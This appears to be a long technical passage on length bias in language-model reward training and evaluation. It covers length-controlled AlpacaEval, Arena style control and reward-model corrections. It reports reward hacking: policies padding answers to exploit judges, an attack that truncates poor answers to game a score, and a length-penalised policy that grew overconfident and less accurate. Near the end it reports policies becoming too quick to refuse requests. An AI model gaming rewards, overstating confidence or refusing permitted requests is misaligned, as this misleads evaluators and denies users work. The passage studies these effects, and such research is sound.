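Changing the length pressure during training and then measuring accuracy gives the clearest separation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared standard GRPO against both fixed length limits and a method that lowers the reward for responses that are long relative to others in their group. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and the easier MATH500 after 800 training steps.

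| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Reward reduced for relative length | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The stricter limit removed three quarters of the tokens on MATH500 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it lowered accuracy on AIME by 8.5 points. The adaptive method shortened AIME responses by about a third without lowering accuracy, so standard GRPO had used more tokens than necessary even on hard problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the accuracy differences there are less certain than the length differences.

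Longer reasoning can improve a model's most common answer while making its individual answers less reliable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared trained policies with different average lengths. The accuracy of individual responses rose up to an intermediate length, then levelled off or fell. The most frequent answer to each problem continued to be correct more often as length increased, but individual answers became more scattered around it. A user who takes a majority vote over many responses can therefore benefit from length that would not help a user who asks once.

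## Measuring quality with length held fixed

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key, so a person or another model has to compare the answers. If a model's answers get longer in training and also win more comparisons, the win rate doesn't show how much the answers improved, because the judge may favour length. Since 2024, evaluators have tried to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

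### Three ways to lengthen an answer

Suppose someone asks what a palindrome is, and the short answer is "a word or phrase that reads the same backwards as forwards". A model could add a dozen words to it in several ways:

- repetition: it restates the definition in other words
- a relevant example: it gives the word "level" and spells it in both directions
- correct but unwanted detail: it explains that the term comes from the Greek for "running back again"

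Repetition makes the answer worse because it takes time to read and adds nothing. The example makes it better for most readers. The etymology is true, but it improves the answer only for a reader curious about it. A judge that favored length would prefer all three to the short answer. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would penalize all three at the same rate, so it would correctly cancel the credit for the repetition but also cancel the credit the example deserves.

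Length is a confounder if it influences the judge directly, so that part of the measured gap between two models is unrelated to quality, and a by-product if the judge responds to useful content that takes up space. Ordinary voting records can look the same in both cases. Suppose one model's answers contain on average one more useful point than the other's, at 50 words per point. If the judge ignores length and adds 1 to the score for each point, that model will win about 73 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the extra 50 words are padding and the judge adds 0.02 per word, the win rate is the same.

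A regression on length would find a slope of 0.02 per word whether the extra words were padding or useful points. Setting the length difference to zero would then lower both win rates to 50 per cent, which is correct for padding but wrong for useful points. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to measure the content directly or change the length while holding the content fixed.

### Desirability and information mass

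Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, made changes of this kind to GPT-4's answers. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x).

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer regardless of its length, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is higher when the answer contains more that the instruction alone would not predict. A probability and an entropy have no common unit, so the formula can't predict a particular win rate, and the experiments test only whether each part matters.

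GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's 805 chatbot prompts under various extra instructions. A GPT-4 judge then compared each set of answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, so a set of equal quality would win 50 per cent of the time. Pasting the same answer three times left the information mass unchanged and brought the win rate below 50 per cent. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had about as much information mass as the ordinary ones but won far less often. GPT-4 won 65.8 per cent of the time when told to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly and 16.0 per cent when told to be brief.

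This judge therefore distinguished repetition from relevant detail and did not judge by length alone. Its response to correct but unwanted detail is harder to predict, because detail such as the etymology of a word the user asked about is harder to reject than unrelated material. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer, while the human judge chose a shorter one.

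The directions also change several things at once. A model told to cover every aspect may check its facts more carefully, and one told to be brief may leave out a necessary step. Pasting an answer three times isolates length better, but few real models pad their answers that way. Hu and colleagues also combined the successful directions in one prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. It raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers to 70.2 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 15.5 to 29.9 per cent. A model's rank on a leaderboard that uses raw win rate therefore depends partly on the prompt its developers give it.

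### How a length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval originally reported a raw win rate. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each of 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers did not control for the judge's preference for longer answers because people had shown similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, systems could exploit that preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

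Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψ·γₓ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the length difference on an instruction, s is the standard deviation of d across instructions, and φ is the weight of length in the judge's decision. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. γₓ measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1, so the first 100 extra words count for more than the next 100.

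After fitting the formula, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and recalculate the probability for each instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and s is 100 words. The table follows it through two instructions.

| | Instruction A | Instruction B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words in the model's answer | 100 | 200 | 150 |
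| Length term | 0.76 | 0.96 | |
| Instruction term | 0.6 | −0.6 | |
| Chance of winning at actual lengths | 72% | 49% | 61% |
| Chance of winning at equal lengths | 55% | 27% | 41% |

The model wins most comparisons at its actual lengths, but the regression predicts that it would lose most at equal lengths. This predicted win rate keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50 per cent, and if one model beats another 60 per cent of the time, the other wins 40 per cent. Dividing a win rate by answer length would generally break both properties.

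Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, but fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the scores of older ones. Each model also has its own weight for length, which the regression has to estimate from how that model's results differ between its longer and shorter answers.

### Verbose and concise prompts

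Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could manipulate the score. They told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still providing the necessary information. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, raw | Standard, controlled | Verbose, raw | Verbose, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
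| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

On the raw measure, one sentence in the prompt raised Claude 2.1 from level with the older GPT-4 to almost 9 points ahead. With length controlled, the same sentence only brought Claude 2.1 level with the older GPT-4. Across the models tested, controlling for length reduced the standard deviation of the win rate over the three prompts from about 25 per cent of the average win rate to 10 per cent.

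That summary slightly overstates the improvement, because the correction also raised most of the averages. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts narrowed from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it disappeared. For the older GPT-4 it narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Some remaining gap is reasonable, because a concise answer can omit something the user needed, and a good measure of quality should reflect that.

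The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human judgments. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on model responses, and found that the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If there were no ties, the typical difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

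Open models that had gone through preference training dropped the most in rank, while many proprietary models with shorter answers rose. The older GPT-4 climbed 20 places. A DPO-trained version of the open model Mistral, submitted by Snorkel, fell eight places; its answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. The pattern fits the suspicion that developers had been exploiting the judge, deliberately or not, when tuning their models for the leaderboard.

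All these figures date from early 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. They show that the method worked on that generation of models, but a different judge could need a different correction.

### Style control on Arena

The human votes used as the reference can themselves be biased toward longer responses. Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard" for reasons like this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports another problem, that providers' top scores on Arena appear to rise with the number of models they release.

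In August 2024, the research group that had started the site took up the question of length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, called style control. Arena's ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry fit that gives each model, rather than each response, a strength. Style control adds terms for answer length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

P(A preferred) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + Σ γⱼ·zⱼ),

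where zⱼ is the difference between the two answers in feature j and γⱼ is the weight of that feature. The fit estimates the strengths and weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Before normalisation, the ratio is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the shorter pair.

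The weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one normalised unit longer therefore had about 28 per cent higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 56 per cent. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be due to their length.

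Suppose model A is weaker than model B by 0.10, but its answers are one unit longer. A would win with probability logistic(−0.10 + 0.249), or 54 per cent, so the ordinary fit would rank it above B. Style control would rank it below B, because A would win only 47.5 per cent of the time if their answers were equally long. Similar changes in rank affected several well-known models.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
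|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the adjustment for length and formatting, two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped well below it. On a subset of hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. The leader didn't change in either ranking, so length and formatting explained much of the order in the middle of the table but not who was at the top.

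Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the method's list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). A rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. LMArena, the company that grew out of the original project, released its ranking code, including the style adjustment, in December 2025.

Style control was still in use in 2026, by which time the company had shortened its name to Arena. Arena's public dataset covers ten kinds of task. It publishes rankings with and without style control for four of them, which are text, images that users upload, web search and documents. For web development and for generating or editing images and video, it publishes only the ranking without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ranking without style control the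 default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena added two further terms to the fit for the same four tasks. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into contests between two models, and voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena's June leaderboard for agents relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. A long reply probably influences these signals less than it influences a vote, although it could still affect whether a user seems satisfied.

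### When longer answers deserve to win

Critics object that these adjustments can remove credit for real quality along with the bias, and LMSYS acknowledges this about its own method. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and a regression on votes can't separate the effect of the added length from that of the added quality. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials that vary length directly.

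Hu and colleagues found evidence for the objection when they compared raw and length-controlled win rates with human judgments. They also tested their own method, AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length instead of adjusting the win rate statistically. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, each covering a 200-word range, up to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with the reference from the same range. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, of GPT-4's answers under three prompts.

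| Prompt | People, usual reference | GPT-4 judge, usual reference | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched reference | GPT-4 judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With the usual reference, the human votes were much closer to the raw win rates than to the length-controlled ones. Hu and colleagues take this as a fault in the length-controlled estimate. But that estimate is of what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, whereas the voters saw answers of unequal length. If people are themselves too fond of long answers, win rates that are properly corrected for length should differ from their votes.

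Votes on answers of similar length are a fairer test. The length-controlled estimate was only 2 points below the result of those votes for the detailed prompt, but more than 9 points below it for the prompt that also asked for relevance and logic. People still preferred the answers from this second prompt when the rival answer was about as long, so the regression probably attributed part of a real improvement to length.

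However, the two methods measure slightly different things. The regression estimates what would happen if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, while AdapAlpaca adjusts the reference to the length of the model's answer. GPT-4 may pad an answer when it has to reach 600 words, which would make the reference easier to beat. The matching is also loose, since a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word one. So the 9-point gap can't be attributed entirely to error in the regression.

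Human voters also responded to length about as strongly as GPT-4 did. Win rates across the three prompts ranged from 10.8 to 66.7 per cent with human voters and from 16.0 to 70.2 per cent with GPT-4. The matched comparisons suggest that this was partly a shared bias and partly because the longer answers were better. When the reference answers were about as long, the best answers still won more than 50 per cent of the time, but their margin above 50 per cent shrank by roughly half.

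The value of extra length also depends on how long the answer already is. In the votes on Compar:IA, longer answers had a much larger advantage when the answers were short. In an answer about palindromes, a second sentence is likely to give an example, while a tenth is more likely to give the etymology. Correcting for length with a single weight will therefore tend to penalize useful additions to short answers too much and rambling in long ones too little. The tanh in AlpacaEval and the proportional difference in style control both allow for diminishing returns, but neither takes into account what the extra words contain.

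Judges can also penalize short answers too heavily. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. The paper proposes rating qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall score. This improved language models' judgments, particularly of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowd workers' judgments. A separate accuracy rating at least lets a developer see when a long answer won despite being wrong, which adjusting for length alone would not reveal.

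Dubois and colleagues state that their measure assumes the evaluator wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. That assumption is sensible for someone choosing between two training methods, who could ask either model to write more or less. But someone choosing a chatbot receives answers at the lengths the model writes, so the raw win rate is closer to their experience, provided the judge's preference for detail matches theirs.

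### Lengths that a model never writes

Adjusting to equal length is most reliable when the model's answers are sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than the baseline's. If they are always longer, the estimate at zero length difference lies outside the data, so it depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose.

This could fail in an extreme case. Suppose a model's answers are 300 words longer than the baseline's on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Then d/s is around 6, where tanh is almost exactly 1, so the length term is nearly equal to φ on practically every instruction. The regression can estimate the sum θ + φ, but not θ and φ separately. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on large values of φ, so the fit would assign nearly all of the sum to θ, the model's general advantage. The score of a uniformly long-winded model could therefore go mostly uncorrected. Real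 models' answers vary more in length than this, but the problem gets worse as their lengths overlap less with the baseline's.

The penalty on φ guards against the opposite attack, in which a developer cuts every poor answer to a few characters and leaves intact only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. Short answers would then always lose and longer ones would always win, so a regression without the penalty would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9 per cent without the penalty and 12.2 per cent with it, which is still more than three times the raw figure.

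One simpler correction calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two. The same attack raised that score by about 41 points, because a few good answers in one group could determine half of it. Another correction divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The attack raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the score was more sensitive to verbose prompts and agreed slightly less well with Arena.

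AdapAlpaca needs no extrapolation because the judge compares two real answers of similar length, but it requires good reference answers at every length. Style control instead fits one weight for length to the votes on all models. If one model never writes short answers, the estimate relies on votes on other models' short answers. This works only if length affects votes in the same way for every model and task, and Arena's experience with search suggests that this isn't always true.

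### Correcting the score and correcting the model

Even a perfect length-controlled win rate does not change the reward that trained the model. Hu and colleagues measured three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after DPO. Training made the answers 39 to 45 per cent longer and raised the win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual reference, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of matching length. Most of the improvement therefore remained when length was matched. But users of the trained models would still get the longer answers, however the evaluator scored them.

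A corrected score can influence training indirectly. Length-controlled win rate gives a model less credit for being wordy, so a developer who uses it to choose among finished models has less reason to keep a training method that mainly adds words. Within each training run, though, the policy still receives whatever the reward model gives for extra tokens. Dubois and colleagues suggest applying their adjustment to the rewards. This might not work, because a correction that fits a fixed set of answers may not fit the answers a policy writes once it trains against the corrected reward.

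Classical reinforcement learning has no exact counterpart to these methods. The closest is the Walker2D experiment, in which Reda and colleagues left out the survival bonus when they scored the trained policies. The change in scoring showed that the walker had learned only to balance, but it did not make the walker step forward.

The experimenters could correct for episode length much more easily than an evaluator can correct for response length, because they had chosen the per-step bonus themselves. After training with a bonus of 5, they only had to leave 5T out of the score for an episode of T steps, and they could still measure the rest of the reward. Nobody knows how much a judge's preferences favor each additional token or can observe quality separately from those preferences, so the evaluator has to estimate both from the same comparisons.

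Reda and colleagues also did not compare walkers at equal episode lengths. A walker that stayed upright longer could still score higher by covering more distance. A length-controlled win rate removes the bonus for length, but it may also remove credit for what the extra words contribute. The closest language-model equivalent of the walkers' score would give no credit for length itself and full credit for each useful point, which requires a judge that can recognise useful points.

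## Corrections for length during training

A developer who wants shorter answers has to change the reward that the policy trains on. Most corrections aim to remove the length slope b from that reward and keep the quality q unchanged. Some change how the reward model learns, some adjust its scores afterwards, and some penalize the policy directly for length.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

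Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together on the same comparisons, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. Their method, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' judgments, so either model can account for a person's choice. They expected the small model to learn length, because small models with high learning rates tend to pick up simple patterns and because they added random noise to its input, which blurs what the words mean but not how many there are. After training, they discarded the small model and used only the main one to score the policy's answers.

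Suppose the small network gives the longer of two answers an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the main network scores the two answers equally, the combined prediction is also 80 per cent. When the longer answer won, the loss is 0.22 instead of the 0.69 it would be without the small network, so the main network learns little from the pair. When the shorter answer won, the loss is 1.61, and the main network must account for the result using the answers' content. Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO that works in much the same way, but they fixed its size in advance.

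According to a survey by Lamparth and colleagues, people, GPT-4 and simulated annotators all preferred the resulting policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model, with win rates between 57 and 61 per cent. Its answers were also shorter. But the method doesn't restrict the small network to length, so the network could also learn other simple patterns, some of which may be good reasons to prefer an answer.

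*ODIN* (2024) makes the division explicit. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of one network. One head gives a quality score Q and the other a length score L, and the two add up when the model predicts a comparison:

P(y₁ preferred) = logistic(Q₁ + L₁ − Q₂ − L₂).

A second loss, calculated over each batch of responses, pushes the heads apart:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

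The lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. The policy then trains on Q alone.

*ODIN* trained many policies with different settings and compared the best score each method reached at a given answer length. With both PPO and a simpler algorithm, its reward model led to higher scores at the same length than an ordinary reward model did, even though the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget. Changing PPO's settings helped less. A stronger KL penalty shortened answers but lowered their scores. Tighter limits on each policy update raised the score at a given length by about 2.5 points. Reusing older samples, which should have kept the policy from drifting, made long answers more likely.

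Two later attempts to reproduce the benefit did not find it. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared ODIN's policy with an uncorrected one, and a GPT-4o judge preferred ODIN's answers 28 per cent of the time and the uncorrected policy's 31 per cent. ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the others 261, so a length bias in the judge would have favoured the uncorrected policy. In the second attempt, ODIN's policy did worse than the model it started from, which suggests that the training run itself had failed.

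Bu and colleagues also found that separating length from quality more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Their version keeps the length head and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. The resulting policy won 37 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28 per cent, with answers of 228 tokens.

### Changing the comparisons

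Ordinary preference data rarely isolates the effect of length, because two answers to a question usually differ in both length and content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) adds counterfactual pairs that differ mainly in length or mainly in content. For the question about palindromes, one pair might contain the definition and a wordier version of it. Another might contain two answers of equal length, one with a good example and the other with a wrong one.

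In a single model with 3 billion parameters, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after PPO from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent, with shorter answers. The check on the reward model itself is less convincing. Lamparth and colleagues point out that it used only pairs in which the shorter response had won, so a reward model that always preferred the shorter response would have passed perfectly.

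Response-conditioned modelling, from a 2026 paper by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, keeps the response fixed and varies the prompt. A 150-word answer meets a request for at most 200 words but not one for at most 100, so it should score higher with the first prompt. The reward model can then learn to treat length as a possible user request, separate from quality. This method also improved on its baseline after PPO.

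### Correcting scores after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its output:

corrected score = R(y) − average score of responses about as long as y.

The method estimates the average score at each length by local regression. It fits a line to the responses closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, so the overall trend can be curved. The correction assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 2.9 points on average. When the corrected scores supplied the preferences for DPO, length-controlled win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points.

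This calibration almost removed the correlation between length and reward across AlpacaEval but slightly increased it within prompts. This can happen if, for example, answers to an easy question average 100 words and score about 1, while answers to a harder one average 300 words and score about 3. Suppose length makes no difference to the score within either question. Across both questions, the score still rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting this trend lowers the score of a 350-word answer by one point relative to a 250-word answer to the same question, so the corrected reward favours shorter answers.

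On GSM8K, all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same prompt after the calibration. Harder problems probably get longer answers and lower scores, so scores fall as length increases, and subtracting that trend adds reward for longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues tested how correcting for length changes the answers a reward model selects. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one with and without a correction. They compared the calibration with nulling, which removes the direction for length from a reward model's internal representation. The AlpacaEval columns give the length-controlled win rate of the corrected choice over the uncorrected one, so 50 means no change. The GSM8K columns give the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

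| Reward model | AlpacaEval, calibrated | AlpacaEval, nulled | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, calibrated | GSM8K, nulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |

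Nulling improved the choices of four reward models on AlpacaEval, and calibration improved those of two. Both corrections made the AllenAI model's choices worse, perhaps because the uncorrected model had no preference for long answers. Most of the differences are small, and they are weak evidence about the DPO results, which come from other models and use the scores differently.

### Fitting a curve and retraining

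Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, but they use it to retrain the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then sees only the number of tokens in each response and learns to predict the reward from it. Finally, the reward model trains further on

Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation of its score with the curve's prediction|.

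Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the reward model changes. Because the curve can bend, the method can remove a bias that is steep up to 100 tokens and flat afterwards, which a constant correction per token would fit badly.

They compared the method with ODIN and a subtracted length penalty on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns split the reward model's accuracy by which response people had preferred. In the "best of 8" columns, the reward model picks one of eight answers, and in the DPO columns it labels the training pairs. Both win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting model.

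| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred (%) | Accuracy, shorter preferred (%) | Best of 8, win rate (%) | Best of 8, tokens | DPO, win rate (%) | DPO, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 | 57.7 | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 | 58.9 | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 | 62.2 | 174 |

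The fitted curve made the reward model less accurate when people had preferred the longer response and more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one, with almost no change overall. The ordinary model had apparently gained part of its accuracy on the first group just by favouring longer responses. The DPO-trained policy then wrote answers about a third shorter and won more often. Results on Gemma2-9B were in the same direction, although the gain over ODIN after DPO was only 1.5 percentage points.

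### Charging the policy for length

A length penalty is simpler, because it needs no change to the reward model. The policy trains on

R(y) − α·n,

where the developer chooses α. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, a related penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of three datasets. *ODIN* gives one reason why α is hard to set. The relation between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's answers change, so a value that suits the start of training may be wrong later. A tuned constant still improved scores at a given length, but by less than the two heads did.

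A subtracted penalty also pays the policy for writing less even if the answer is bad. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that such penalties reduced the task reward at every strength it tried, because the policy quickly cut length at the expense of quality. Its alternative, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward instead:

rescaled reward = R(y) / (1 + α·n/n̄),

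where n̄ is the average length of the answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt.

With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward, and one half as long keeps 86 per cent. Halving an average-length answer therefore adds about 0.095 if its original reward is 0.9, about 0.011 if it is 0.1, and nothing if it is zero. Measuring length against the group's average also allows longer answers on harder problems, which a fixed limit would cut off.

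Multiplying rewards to penalize length works only if they can't be negative, since shrinking a negative reward would favor long answers. For chat, the researchers therefore used logistic(R(y) − R(reference answer)), which lies between 0 and 1. The subtraction also cancels the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores, which would otherwise change the strength of the length penalty.

The researchers set α to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never fell below its group's average reward. They left out groups in which every answer was correct, because no value of α can keep the longer answers in such a group from falling below the average.

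The chat experiments trained Qwen3 models for 400 steps against a Skywork reward model. The models were evaluated on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval with length-controlled win rates and Arena-Hard-Auto without length control.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
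| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR3 raised the larger model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length. Plain GRPO reached 90.6, so most of the gain came from preference training itself. GR3 scored slightly higher than plain GRPO with answers half as long. If the judge favours long answers, this comparison understates GR3's improvement. On AlpacaEval, plain GRPO lowered the smaller model's score, while GR3 raised it.

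The penalty in these runs was tiny. With α at 0.00133, an answer twice as long as the average lost about 0.13 per cent more of its reward than an average one. This can still influence training because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the answers score almost equally. Answer lengths under GR3 rose, then fell, which the paper interprets as the policy improving its answers before shortening them.

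### Shorter answers with more wrong facts

Correcting for length during training may also change other aspects of a model's behavior. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty of λ·n/100 from the reward. They ran λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, then tested the policies on held-out questions.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. The fifth row of the table gives the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after a user objected.

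| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Mean stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Confidence higher when correct (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| Correct answers abandoned (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

With the length penalty at λ = 8, the policy was wrong more often, stated more confidence, and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. None of this happened without the penalty, so preference training alone was not the cause. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. At λ = 4, responses were shorter, but most other changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

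Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy starts exploiting another flawed feature of the reward once the first is removed. They suggest that confidence replaced length as the exploited feature. Hedging takes words, and earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. A policy penalized for each token can therefore shorten its answers and gain reward by dropping its qualifications.

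This explains the overconfidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and leaving out a hedge doesn't make a fact wrong. The researchers did not test whether the policy was earning more of its reward from confidence. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 was 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can damage factual accuracy, but it used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

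In other settings, optimization pressure might shift from length to other behaviors. Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty with PPO on three larger models and found that the win rate still declined late in training. Their examples suggest that the policies had become too quick to refuse requests.

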